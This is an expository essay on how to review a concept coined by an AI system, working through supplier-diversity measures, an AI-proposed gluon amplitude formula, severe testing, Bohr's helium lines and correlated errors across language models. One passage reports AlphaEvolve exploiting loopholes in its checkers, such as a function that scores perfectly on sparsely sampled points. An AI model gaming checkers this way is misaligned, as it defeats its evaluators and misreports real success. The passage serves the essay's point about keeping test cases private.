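At order 0, the formula gives the number of suppliers, and at order 2 it gives the spread number. It is undefined at order 1, but its values approach the exponential of entropy as the order approaches 1. As the order grows, they approach one divided by the largest share. With k equal shares, the sum is k · (1/k)^q = k^(1−q), and raising that to the power 1/(1−q) gives k. Every order therefore passes the equal-shares test, which leaves infinitely many alternatives to the spread number.

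Another test that Jost discusses also fails to distinguish them. If one splits every species into two equal halves, say males and females, and counts the halves as separate species, the effective number should double, and it does for every order. For shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, the spread number goes from 2.67 to 5.33, and the exponential of entropy from 2.83 to 5.66.

The choice of order can matter a great deal in practice. Jost mentions a community whose effective number of species is 100 at order 0, 50 at order 1 and 30 at order 2. He considers order 1 special because it weights each species exactly by its frequency, without favouring rare or common ones. That is a reason to prefer the exponential of entropy, but it depends on what the measure ought to do, which no special case establishes. A theorem in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) shows that a longer list of requirements can single out one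 order, but somebody then has to defend the list. Ecologists and economists have not even agreed on the vocabulary. Jost called the effective numbers "true" diversities, and Hoffmann and Hoffmann objected in *Is there a "true" diversity?* (2008) that they are not what the name suggests.

### Agreement that means little

An AI system could report that the spread number gives the right answer for every number of equal shares from 1 to 1,000. A single line of algebra covers all 1,000 cases, including the firm with one supplier (k = 1), and every Hill number gives the right answer in all of them. A reviewer therefore learns more from testing one firm with very unequal shares than from testing 999 firms with equal shares.

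A concept cannot fail a special case that its definition guarantees. Jost converts an index into an effective number by finding how many equal shares would give the same value of the index. For example, the sum of the cubed shares is 10/64 when the shares are ½, ¼ and ¼. With D equal shares the sum would be 1/D², so D is the square root of 6.4, or about 2.53. Any new effective number coined this way will give k for k equal shares, because it is defined as the equivalent number of equal shares. This is a sensible way to build a measure, but the reviewer should not count that result as a successful test.

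Some special cases checked in a proof assistant do little to test a concept because they follow directly from a definition or convention. Many entries in the Liquid Tensor Experiment's folder hold "by definition", meaning that Lean can confirm them just by unfolding both sides. These entries help a reader understand a definition, but they give no independent evidence that it is the right one. Stipulated values, such as zero for a division by zero, are no better as tests. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), which describes an AI theorem prover, notes that Lean also sets the derivative to zero where a function has none. If an AI system coins a notion of steepness based on Lean's derivative and reports that it is zero at the sharp corner of |x|, the result reflects only that convention.

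Agreement is also weak evidence if the system may adjust the concept until it fits. Suppose the firm's purchasing manager judges that shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ are worth about 2.5 suppliers. The system could switch to the Hill number of order 3.25, which gives 2.50. But it could have matched any judgement between 2 and 3 by choosing another order, so the match is no evidence for the formula. The reviewer should hold the order at 3.25 and ask the manager about a second firm, the one that places half its orders with one supplier and divides the rest equally among nine. The formula then gives about 2.7. If the manager's answer is five, the formula has failed, and changing the order again would spoil the fit with the first firm.

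## Checking limits, symmetries and units

The spread number, the exponential of entropy and one divided by the largest share agree in the cases where people know the effective number of suppliers. To tell them apart, the reviewer can consider a firm for which some quantity is very large or very small. A complicated description often becomes simpler at such extremes, so the reviewer may know the right answer there even if nobody knows it for ordinary firms. In physics, for example, quantum mechanics reduces to classical mechanics when Planck's constant is negligible, wave optics to ray optics when the wavelength is negligible, and statistical mechanics to thermodynamics when there are very many particles (Berry 2002, *Singular Limits*).

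Extreme cases also magnify the differences between measures. For shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, the spread number and the exponential of entropy differ by about 6%, which is too little to matter. For a firm with more extreme shares, they can differ by a factor of four.

### One large supplier and many small ones

Suppose the firm places 90% of its orders with one supplier and divides the other 10% equally among N small ones. Each small supplier has a share of 0.1/N, so the squared shares add up to

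0.9² + N · (0.1/N)² = 0.81 + 0.01/N.

As N grows, the second term vanishes and the spread number tends to 1/0.81, or about 1.235. The entropy is

H = −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log(0.1/N) ≈ 0.325 + 0.1 log N,

so its exponential is about 1.384 · N^0.1. That grows slowly, but it has no upper bound.

| Small suppliers (N) | Spread number | Exponential of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.220 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1.234 | 2.19 |
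| 10,000 | 1.235 | 3.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.235 | 5.51 |

Either column could be right, so the reviewer has to find out which behaviour the argument assumes. If the supply-risk report treats a firm as exposed whenever one supplier has 90% of the orders, it needs a measure that levels off, because losing that supplier stops 90% of deliveries no matter how many small ones remain. But if the report advises the firm to sign up small suppliers until the effective number reaches 2, the firm can't reach that target on the spread number, which never exceeds 1.235. With the exponential of entropy, forty small suppliers would be enough.

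All Hill numbers passed the test with equal shares, but the same limit separates them into two groups. Those of order above 1 level off, and those of order 1 or below grow without bound. The limit helps much less in choosing between orders 2 and 3, which level off at 1.235 and 1.171.

### Symmetries and units

A symmetry is a change that should make no difference. Listing the suppliers in another order should not alter their effective number, and it doesn't alter the spread number, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This is clear from the formula, so the test adds little. The test would be more useful if the AI system had calculated its number by going down a list and comparing each supplier with the one before. The reviewer could then shuffle the list and recalculate.

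The reviewer also has to decide whether a symmetry should hold. Swapping two suppliers' shares should not change the effective number of suppliers, but it may change the firm's risk if one of the two is in an earthquake zone.

Checking units is similar, since a conclusion should not depend on whether the firm keeps its accounts in euros or in thousands of euros. Shares are pure numbers, and so is the spread number. Suppose a later chapter puts amounts of money into the formula instead of shares. Orders of 5, 2.5 and 2.5 million euros then give 1/37.5, or about 0.027, and the same orders entered in thousands of euros give a number a million times smaller. The result has the unit "one over euros squared", although a number of suppliers should have no unit of money. For amounts x, the correct formula is (Σx)²/Σx², which gives about 2.67 in any currency.

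A units check cannot find every mistake. The expression (Σx)³/Σx³ has no units either, and it gives this firm, which has only three suppliers, an effective number of 6.4.

### The gluon formula of February 2026

In early 2026, physicists used checks of this kind to test a formula proposed by an AI model. The formula concerns the scattering amplitudes of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists use these amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a given way. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which one gluon has negative helicity (roughly, it spins against its direction of motion) and all the others have positive helicity. "Tree" means that the calculation includes only the simplest interaction diagrams, those without closed loops.

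Textbooks give this amplitude as zero. Each of the n gluons has a polarization vector, and a suitable choice of reference direction makes all these vectors perpendicular to one another. A diagram can then contribute only if it pairs each vector with a momentum, but it supplies at most n − 2 momenta. The physicists noticed that this choice is impossible when the gluons meet an alignment condition they call half-collinear. For real momenta, this condition requires a spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space.

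Physicists worked out the amplitudes for up to six gluons by hand, and the six-gluon expression had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro reduced these expressions to short products for the case where one gluon comes in and the rest go out, and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then reached the same formula and proved it after reasoning for about 12 hours. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that the physicists spent a week checking the solution by hand. An earlier model had made no progress on the problem the previous spring.

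Under the alignment condition, what remains of each gluon's momentum is an arrow in a plane, and all the arrows add up to zero. Let sg(a, b) be +1 if the shorter turn from arrow a to arrow b is clockwise and −1 if it is anticlockwise. With gluon 1 coming in, the formula for four gluons is

A(1,2,3,4) = ½[sg(1, 2) + sg(2, 3)] · ½[sg(1, 2+3) + sg(3, 4)],

where 2+3 stands for the sum of those two arrows. Each further gluon adds one more factor of the same form. Every factor is −1, 0 or 1, and so is the amplitude.

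The strongest check was the Berends–Giele recursion, a standard method that builds amplitudes for many gluons from smaller pieces and is equivalent to adding up all the diagrams. A formula that satisfies it for every n is correct. The proof shows that almost all the terms of the recursion vanish when one gluon comes in and the rest go out, and that what is left equals the product. Agreement for three to six gluons would have been much weaker evidence, since the model had derived its pattern from those cases.

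By Weinberg's soft theorem, when the energy of one gluon goes to zero, the amplitude must become the amplitude without that gluon, multiplied by a known factor. For gluon 4, the factor is ½[sg(3, 4) + sg(4, 1)]. Because the arrows add up to zero, sg(1, 2+3) equals sg(4, 1), so this is the second factor of the formula, and the first factor is the amplitude for three gluons. The same holds for any n, because removing the last gluon removes the last factor. A formula built by multiplying such factors together passes this part of the test easily. Guevara and colleagues found that the formula also satisfies the theorem for the other outgoing gluons, which takes more work to check and was more likely to fail.

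Two of the checks are symmetries. These amplitudes depend on the order of the gluons around a circle, so the choice of starting gluon should not matter. This property, cyclicity, could not have failed for the new formula, because the formula covers only cases in which gluon 1 is incoming, and the physicists used cyclicity to define the amplitude when a different gluon is incoming. Cyclicity did test their general recursion, where it is not apparent. The second symmetry, reflection, could have failed for both the formula and the recursion. Reversing the order of the gluons must leave the amplitude unchanged for an even number of gluons and reverse its sign for an odd number. In the four-gluon formula, this reversal swaps the two factors and changes the sign of each, so the product stays the same.

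The U(1) decoupling identity comes from replacing one gluon with a photon. Photons do not interact with gluons, so the amplitudes for every position the photon can take in the circle must add up to zero. A reviewer can try this with four arrows. If gluons 2, 3 and 4 have the arrows (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 5), then particle 1 has (−3, −6).

| Order around the circle | First factor | Second factor | Amplitude |
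|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 4, 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The amplitudes add up to zero, as they should. If the second factor had a minus sign between its two terms, the amplitudes would be 0, 0 and 1, and the identity would fail.

The Kleiss–Kuijf relations are further equations between amplitudes with different orders. They reduce the number of independent orders from (n−1)!/2 to (n−2)!, or from 360 to 120 for seven gluons. They could also have failed, but they are not a wholly separate test, because the decoupling identities already imply them for up to six gluons (Dunbar 2026, *Color Decompositions of the Two Loop Amplitudes of Yang-Mills theory*).

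None of these conditions fixes the overall size of the amplitudes. If every amplitude were twice as large, cyclicity, reflection, both sets of identities and the soft theorem would all still hold. Only a direct calculation or a known case, such as the three-gluon amplitude, rules that out. Guevara (2026) later proved in *Gluons and Knots* that the three-gluon case and a short list of laws determine the amplitude completely.

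Units play little part in the gluon formula, because doubling the length of every arrow changes no sign. They matter more in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), in which Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, working with GPT-5.2 Pro, extended the result to gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity. The graviton amplitude contains the areas spanned by pairs of arrows, and each term for n gravitons has to multiply exactly n − 2 areas. For five gravitons the general formula has 44 terms, so a reviewer could check that each one multiplies three areas. The amplitude also has to stay the same however the gravitons are relabelled, and it does, though nobody could tell by looking at the formula. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), much of the time between the two results went into confirming derivations, checking consistency and writing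 up rather than making conjectures.

Physicists have since built on the gluon formula and tested it in new ways. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues (2026), in *N=4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry*, extended it to a theory with supersymmetry, which relates different kinds of particles. They recovered the known result for three particles and proved that the extended amplitude has a symmetry already known in the theory's other tree amplitudes. They did most of the calculations with Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed them all themselves. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (2026) starts from a calculation in curved spacetime and obtains the four-gluon amplitude from the part that should match flat spacetime. For gravitons, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Minus Graviton Amplitudes from Matrix Theory*, counted states in an apparently different theory. They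 got the same product in the one region they compared and left the others for later. The curved-spacetime calculation and the counting of states are better evidence than another identity of the earlier kind, because each reaches an amplitude by a different method. The supersymmetric extension takes the gluon amplitude as given, so it is not an independent derivation.

The physicists had an advantage over the reviewer of a coined concept, because the conditions that gluon amplitudes must satisfy were known long before GPT-5.2 made its proposal.

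### When a limit misleads

Berry uses a maggot in an apple to illustrate the main difficulty. Finding half a maggot is worse than finding a whole one, and finding a third is worse still, so by extrapolation the worst apple should be one with no maggot. The limit is singular, meaning that the value at the extreme differs from the value approached. He adds that limits in physics are usually singular.

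The textbook result that the gluon amplitude is zero was correct for the momenta it assumed. The amplitude is nonzero only when the gluons are perfectly aligned in a special way, and it is exactly zero however close they come to that alignment. A reviewer who tested the new formula against the known answer of zero would therefore have rejected a correct formula. There had been hints of an exception, such as an earlier remark by the physicist Edward Witten, cited in the gluon paper by Guevara and colleagues, about where such amplitudes can be nonzero. But Krys, in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, recalls using the zero result during a PhD on scattering amplitudes and seeing no reason to question it. When reviewers write down a known answer, it helps to include the conditions under which it was established.

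The number of suppliers also has a singular limit. If a firm has one main supplier and two others whose shares shrink towards zero, the plain count stays at three until those shares reach zero, then drops to one. The spread number falls smoothly to one. The order of two limits can matter as well. Suppose N small suppliers together have a share of ε. If ε goes to zero first, the exponential of entropy goes to 1 and stays there as N grows. If N goes to infinity first, it becomes infinite and stays infinite as ε shrinks towards zero. The spread number goes to 1 in either order. An argument about "many negligible suppliers" may therefore depend on which limit is taken first.

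A correct formula can appear to fail a limit check. When two flashlights shine on the same part of a wall, we see their brightness add up, so 1 + 1 = 2. In wave optics the brightness is 2 + 2 cos 2φ, where φ depends on the position on the wall, so it varies between 0 and 4. The cosine remains as the wavelength shrinks, but the bright and dark stripes get closer together until no eye or detector can separate them and only their average, 2, is visible. Berry uses this case to show that a simpler theory may emerge only after such averaging. A reviewer who finds that a limit fails should check whether the simpler description refers to an average before rejecting the concept.

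The opposite mistake is to trust a formula because it is right at both ends. Take k suppliers and the formula

F = 1 + k(1 − Σp²).

F is 1 if one supplier has all the orders, and k if all k suppliers have equal shares. It is 1.12 for the firm with shares of 98%, 1% and 1%, so it would have passed every known case so far. But suppose a firm divides nearly all its orders equally between two suppliers and places a handful with eight others. The effective number should be close to 2, as both the spread number and the exponential of entropy are, but F is close to 6. F is too high because k counts a supplier with a single order as fully as the largest one. The two limiting cases don't reveal this. When one supplier has all the orders, the term in brackets is zero and k has no effect, and when the shares are equal, every supplier should count in full.

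## Asking for predictions that could fail

The formula 1 + k(1 − Σp²) matched every known answer but was badly wrong for a firm with two main suppliers. An AI system that knows the usual test cases can find such a formula just by looking for one that fits them. The reviewer therefore also needs a case whose answer the system did not have when it made the concept.

A prediction about such a case is a good test if it follows from the concept, would probably fail if the concept were wrong, and is on paper before anyone involved knows the answer. The supply-risk report makes no prediction of this kind, but the reviewer can derive one. Suppose each supplier fails to deliver in a given week with the same probability q, independently of the others. The fraction of the firm's orders that arrives then varies from week to week, with variance

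q(1 − q) · Σp².

For a firm with k equal suppliers, the variance is q(1 − q)/k. This equals the variance for unequal shares when k = 1/Σp², which is the spread number. The firm that places half its orders with one supplier and 1/18 with each of nine others has a spread number of 3.6, so its deliveries should fluctuate as much as those of a firm with 3.6 equal suppliers. The exponential of entropy is 6 for this firm, so using it as the effective number would predict steadier deliveries. We can check which prediction is closer against the firm's delivery records.

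The figure of 3.6 follows algebraically from the two assumptions, so it can't fail if they hold. Comparing it with the records tests whether the suppliers fail equally often and independently, and so whether 3.6 describes this firm's risk. The reviewer should write the assumptions down next to the prediction. Otherwise, if the records point to 2, the system can say afterwards that one supplier was unusually unreliable, and nobody learns anything about the concept.

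### Risk, severity and the likelihood ratio

The philosopher Karl Popper held that only risky predictions can confirm a theory, meaning predictions that people who didn't know the theory would have expected to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that he had in mind Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis, which he thought could explain any event after it had happened. A Hill number has the same fault if the system is allowed to change its order after each result.

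Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, turned this idea into a requirement she calls severity. A claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have refuted it had it been false. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) does not count a claim's survival as evidence if nobody has done anything that could have refuted it. Popper also wanted critics to look where they expected to find faults, which for the spread number means firms with very unequal shares.

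The likelihood ratio puts a number on a single test:

P(result, if the concept is right) / P(result, if the concept is wrong).

Suppose the delivery records are long enough that, if the report is right, the observed number has a 90% chance of falling between 3.2 and 4.0. If the report is wrong, and any value from 1 to 10 is equally likely, that chance is 0.8/9, or about 9%. A result in that range has a likelihood ratio of about 10. If the reviewer had predicted only a number between 1 and 10, the ratio would have been 1, and the result would have given no evidence either way.

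The ratio depends on which alternative "wrong" refers to. If the only alternative is the exponential of entropy, which gives 6, a result between 3.2 and 4.0 might have a 1% chance, and the ratio would be 90. But the Hill number of order 1.9 gives 3.74 for this firm, so the ratio against that alternative is barely above 1. The test can rule out a distant alternative but gives the reviewer almost no evidence against a close one. How much a pass should change the reviewer's confidence in the whole argument is a separate question.

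Trying many formulas can also make a test less severe without changing the likelihood ratio. Suppose the system tried twenty formulas on the same records and reported the one that fitted. If each had a 9% chance of fitting by luck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would fit was about 84%. The reported formula's likelihood ratio is the same as if the system had tried only that formula. Mayo (2025) discusses critics who conclude that severity has no place in inference because they accept the likelihood principle, under which the data matter only through the probabilities that the hypotheses give them. These critics can still distrust the formula by giving it a low probability before the test. Whichever side is right, the reviewer should ask how many formulas the system tried.

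Writing a prediction down beforehand makes searching for a fit harder to hide. Rubin (2025) argues that advance registration does not always make the severity of a test easier to judge, partly because Popper and Mayo meant different things by "severity". Popper was concerned with the theory, and Mayo with the error rates of the procedure. A reviewer who suspects an AI system of searching for a fit is worried about the procedure.

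### Bohr and the helium lines

Niels Bohr's model of the atom passed a test in 1913. Astronomers had found a series of lines in the light of the star ζ Puppis and generally attributed them to hydrogen. In 1912 the spectroscopist Alfred Fowler produced the same lines in a tube containing hydrogen and helium, but not in one with hydrogen alone. Bohr said they came from helium that had lost one of its two electrons. In his model, the frequencies of a one-electron atom are proportional to the square of the nuclear charge, so the constant that sets the scale of the spectrum should be four times as large for this helium as for hydrogen.

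This implied that the lines should also appear in helium without hydrogen, which was a risky prediction because nobody had yet done the experiment. *Early Atomic Models* (2012) reports that Evan Evans soon did it in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory and found the lines. Fowler then objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016, not 4.

Bohr replied in a letter to Nature, *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913). He had treated the nucleus as fixed, but a nucleus of finite mass moves a little as the electron goes round it. Correcting for this means replacing the electron's mass m with mM/(m + M), where M is the mass of the nucleus. The ratio becomes

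4 · (1 + m/M_H) / (1 + m/M_He).

A hydrogen nucleus has about 1,836 times the mass of an electron, and a helium nucleus about 7,294 times. These masses give 4 × 1.000545/1.000137, or 4.00163. *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model*, a history published by the American Institute of Physics, reports that Fowler accepted the answer.

Bohr knew the figure of 4.0016 before he derived it, and his first prediction, exactly 4, had failed. The philosopher Imre Lakatos later called Bohr's handling of these lines "monster-adjustment". The agreement is still strong evidence, because Bohr had nothing to adjust in the correction, which follows from ordinary mechanics and uses masses that came from elsewhere. The agreement also separates the two explanations, since if the lines had come from hydrogen, both series would have had the same constant and the ratio would have been exactly 4.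 Only precise measurements could show the difference. The wavelengths that Edward Pickering published in 1897 would have given 4.00101 or 4.00011, depending on which column of his table one used.

The correction then led to further checks. In 1914 Fowler reversed the calculation, using the spectra to work out the mass of the hydrogen nucleus. *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (2013) reports that he got 1,836 ± 12 electron masses, and the modern value is also about 1,836. Bohr meanwhile calculated that a hydrogen atom with a nucleus three times as heavy should have its lines shifted by about 3.6 parts in 10,000. He looked for the shift in Copenhagen and found nothing, but this did not refute the prediction, because the sample might have contained no such atoms. According to Kragh's *The isotope effect* (2011), physicists saw a shift of this kind in hydrogen chloride in 1920, and in 1932 the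 effect led to the discovery of deuterium, hydrogen with a nucleus twice as heavy. These were predictions in the strict sense, and they came from the correction that Fowler's objection had forced on Bohr.

### When the author already knows the answers

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters when a fact became known. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, yet Worrall notes that serious commentators think Einstein's explanation of it supports general relativity at least as strongly as any new prediction does. Many philosophers therefore ask instead whether the author built the theory to fit the fact. Even fitted data can be good evidence in the right setting. The philosopher Colin Howson gave the example of someone who draws many tickets from an urn, returning each one, finds that 30% are black, and concludes that about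 30% of the urn's tickets are black. The draws support that conclusion very well, but only because everyone already trusts the model of random drawing and a single number was left to estimate, conditions that a coined concept doesn't meet.

It is hard to tell which cases shaped a concept coined by an AI, because the system may have been trained on every textbook case and its account of how it found the concept may leave them out. The philosopher Patrick Maher imagined two people predicting 100 coin flips. One sees the first 99 results, repeats them and guesses the last. The other announces all 100 before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. We trust the second person's last guess much more, because the 99 successes suggest a reliable method. An AI system that gets 99 textbook cases right may be more like the first person, since it may be repeating results from its training data.

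This is a reason to go back to the simple criterion of time and use held-out tests, which the system could not take into account when it made the concept. These can use the firm's unpublished delivery records, if the system never had access to them, or an event that has not happened yet. Suppose the firm moves half of its largest supplier's orders to a new supplier. Its spread number rises from 3.6 to about 6.5, which predicts that the variance of its deliveries will fall by 45%. The exponential of entropy rises from 6 to about 8.5, which predicts a fall of only 29%. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) describes a similar pair of tests for hypotheses about what makes a question difficult. One is to predict the difficulty of unseen questions. The other is to edit a question only in the respect specified in the hypothesis and check whether its difficulty changes in the predicted direction.

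In mathematics a held-out test can be very cheap. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model keeps rewriting programs and a checker scores the results. One problem concerned a p × p × p grid of points, where p is prime and arithmetic starts again from zero after p − 1. The task was to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction. When AlphaEvolve's program worked for many primes, a second AI system derived a formula for the size of its sets, and the mathematicians compared the formula with the sizes they had on record. For one construction, which works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the size is

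p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

At p = 5 the formula gives 53, and counting the points of the set by hand also gives 53. A reviewer can make this check without following the proof. In four dimensions the formula was only approximate, so there was no exact number to compare, and the mathematicians had to check the proof themselves.

In the same experiments, AlphaEvolve by itself found only mediocre constructions for a related problem in two dimensions. When the researchers told it what size was possible, it immediately found much better ones and eventually reached that size. The hint helped the research, but a reviewer who mentions the expected answer can no longer use it as a test. Showing the system less can even improve its ideas. To get programs that generalized, the researchers showed AlphaEvolve the earlier best solutions only for small cases. A reviewer can do the same and keep the larger cases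 for testing.

A system that can see the checker may exploit it. Georgiev and colleagues observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the setup instead of real solutions. Some loopholes came from checkers that tested a condition only at selected points. For instance, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the checker tests only multiples of 0.1, cos(20πx) gets a perfect score, because it equals 1 at those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. Checkers that relied on the answers of cheap language models were also vulnerable. A reviewer should therefore keep some test cases private and choose others at random after the definition is fixed.

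### Giving a fresh reader only the definition

A held-out test shows whether a prediction is true, but not whether it follows from the concept, because the system may have reached it from general knowledge and attached the new term afterwards. To check this, the reviewer can give the definition to a person or model that has not seen the report, describe the cases, and ask what the concept implies. Replacing the name with a neutral label helps, since "spread number" already suggests what the answer should look like.

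If two readers calculate different numbers for the same firm, the definition probably leaves something open, such as whether to count orders or money. If the readers all reach 3.6 for the fluctuations, but only by assuming that suppliers fail independently, the argument depends on that assumption and should state it. If nobody can derive the system's prediction, a step is missing or the prediction does not follow. The reviewer can ask the system for the missing step, but should then test the fuller argument on a new reader.

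Agreement between readers doesn't show whether the prediction is true. It is also weaker evidence than it seems when the readers are language models, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Models that fail together

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of fifteen models did worse than the best single model.

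Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the chance that two checkers both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each accepts it and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% at worst. At a correlation of 0.25, which is what they measured for models' written answers, it is about 2.1%. If both checkers would accept a true prediction 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio of their agreement drops from 180 to about 42, and in the worst case to 18.

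Choosing models from different companies helps less than one would hope. Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation but hardly changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences are related. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, while human panels scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Part of that gap may come from the task, because some of the sentences are ambiguous and the correct answer is whatever most of 100 people chose.

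How often models fail together also varies by subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all seventeen models tested failed together on about 5% of mathematics problems, but they never all failed on the same graduate-level science question. Most of these measurements used models from 2025 or earlier. Today's models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but there is little sign that they have become more independent. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports more agreement between two 2026 models than between two 2024 models, although the newer models were also mostly larger and from closed labs, so the cause is unclear.

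If a calculation can settle the matter, the reviewer should run it instead of asking another model. Otherwise, objections from other models are more useful than their agreement. The mathematician Najib Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks them what is wrong with it. He writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that their objections often save him time, but he does not count their agreement as independent confirmation. This seems right, because a person can check an objection regardless of which model raised it.

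A trick from Gorbett and colleagues also works when the reviewer doesn't know the answer. The reviewer asks each model, in separate conversations, whether firm A has a higher spread number than firm B and whether it has a lower one. A model that answers yes both times has made a mistake, and two models that do so share that mistake. The trick misses any model whose answers are wrong but consistent with each other, such as one that rejects the true statement and accepts the false one.

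### Concepts that predict nothing

Some concepts only organize information, and the reviewer shouldn't demand predictions from them. If the supply-risk report calls any supplier with more than a tenth of the orders a "core supplier", for example, no delivery record could refute that definition. The reviewer can instead ask what the term makes shorter or easier to prove in practice, since a conservative definition adds no conclusions that couldn't in principle be proved without it. A term that only replaces a longer phrase is a harmless abbreviation. The balance of a chessboard is much more useful, because it replaces a search through every arrangement of dominoes with a count of squares.

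A reviewer can roughly count how often a concept is used in reasoning. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) scores a set of hypotheses by the average number of times each is used as a premise in proofs of the observations, divided by the same average for a reference solution. If three hypotheses are used six times in all, the average is two. If the reference solution needs only two hypotheses for six uses, its average is three, and the score is 2/3. A set that fails to explain the observations scores zero. A coined concept has no reference solution, but the reviewer can still count the steps that use a proved fact about it. Steps that only mention its name should be left out, because a term can appear on every page without supporting any of the reasoning.

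A concept can make a prediction years before anyone confirms it, so a demand for predictions need not stop a concept that looks like a failure at first. Bohr's shift for heavy hydrogen looked like a failure for years, but his formula gave the size of the shift from the start. The philosopher Elie Zahar separated hypotheses with no new consequences from those whose consequences nobody has yet confirmed, and Bohr's belonged to the second kind. One may object that good concepts often predict nothing at first, so demanding predictions would have stopped some of them early. Lakatos thought that scientists should judge a line of research by whether it keeps leading to new facts over the long run, rather than judge each theory separately.

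The objection is a good reason not to discard a concept, but the reviewer has to decide now whether to accept an argument, and the argument can only use what the concept already implies. If the supply-risk report recommends that the firm spend money because of its spread number, the possibility that someone will find a use for the number in ten years does not support that recommendation.

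## Searching for counterexamples and judging the repairs

The supply-risk report makes three claims about the spread number, and the tests so far have left the third one alone. This is the chain rule for suppliers (X) and ports (Y), with the average weighted by the suppliers' shares:

log S(X,Y) = log S(X) + the average of log S(Y given X).

The system's claim is that the rule holds for every firm, so a single firm that breaks the rule would refute it. A counterexample is a case in which the definition applies but the claim is false. A reviewer can look for one without knowing how the system produced the claim.

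The rule holds for all the simplest firms. If there is only one supplier, both sides equal the logarithm of that supplier's port spread. If every supplier uses a single port, the last term is zero and the two sides agree. They also agree if every supplier divides its deliveries equally between two ports.

The next case to try is a mixture. Suppose a firm places three equal orders, one with supplier A and two with supplier B, and B ships its two orders through different ports. The three supplier-port combinations have equal shares, so S(X,Y) is 3. The suppliers' shares are 1/3 and 2/3, which gives a spread number of 1.8, and the port spreads are 1 for A and 2 for B. The rule is false because it gives 1.8 × 2^(2/3), or about 2.86, instead of 3.

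If the firm places one more order with A through the same port, the combinations have shares of ½, ¼ and ¼. The rule then gives 2.83, but the correct value is 2.67. The rule's result was too low before the extra order and is too high after it, so replacing the equals sign with an inequality would not fix the rule. The exponential of entropy obeys the rule in both cases, with values of 3 before the extra order and 2.83 after it.

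### Where to look

Euler's formula for polyhedra shows which kinds of cases are worth trying. For a solid with V corners, E edges and F flat faces, it states that V − E + F = 2. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Other solids give other answers:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped cavity | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
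| Two tetrahedra that share one corner | 7 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Cube with a smaller cube stuck to one face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

The cube with a cavity is a boundary case, because people may disagree about whether it is a polyhedron. The two tetrahedra are a degenerate object, because they are joined only at a single point. The cube with a smaller cube on top combines two solids that each satisfy the formula, just as the three-order firm combines two kinds of supplier that each follow the chain rule.

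The picture frame consists of four straight pieces that meet in slanted joints. Each piece has four long faces and four long edges, and each joint adds four corners and four short edges. Corners minus edges plus faces is therefore 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (Martin and Pease, 2013) gives the same sum.

This counterexample is easy to miss. If the front and back of the frame are flat, someone might ignore the joints and count each as one ring-shaped face. The sum is then 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, and the formula seems to hold. But this is because two faults cancel. The two ring-shaped faces each add one to the sum, and the hole through the frame subtracts two. The reviewer therefore has to decide what counts as a face before counting.

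People can also forget a counterexample after finding it. Augustin Cauchy published a proof of the formula in 1811, and the hollow cube and the picture frame appeared in print in 1813. According to Aberdein's *Mathematical Monsters* (2019), mathematicians overlooked the hollow cube until someone rediscovered it in 1832, and works from 1827 and 1858 still missed the picture frame. A reviewer should record every counterexample and test each later version of the claim against it.

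### Letting a program search

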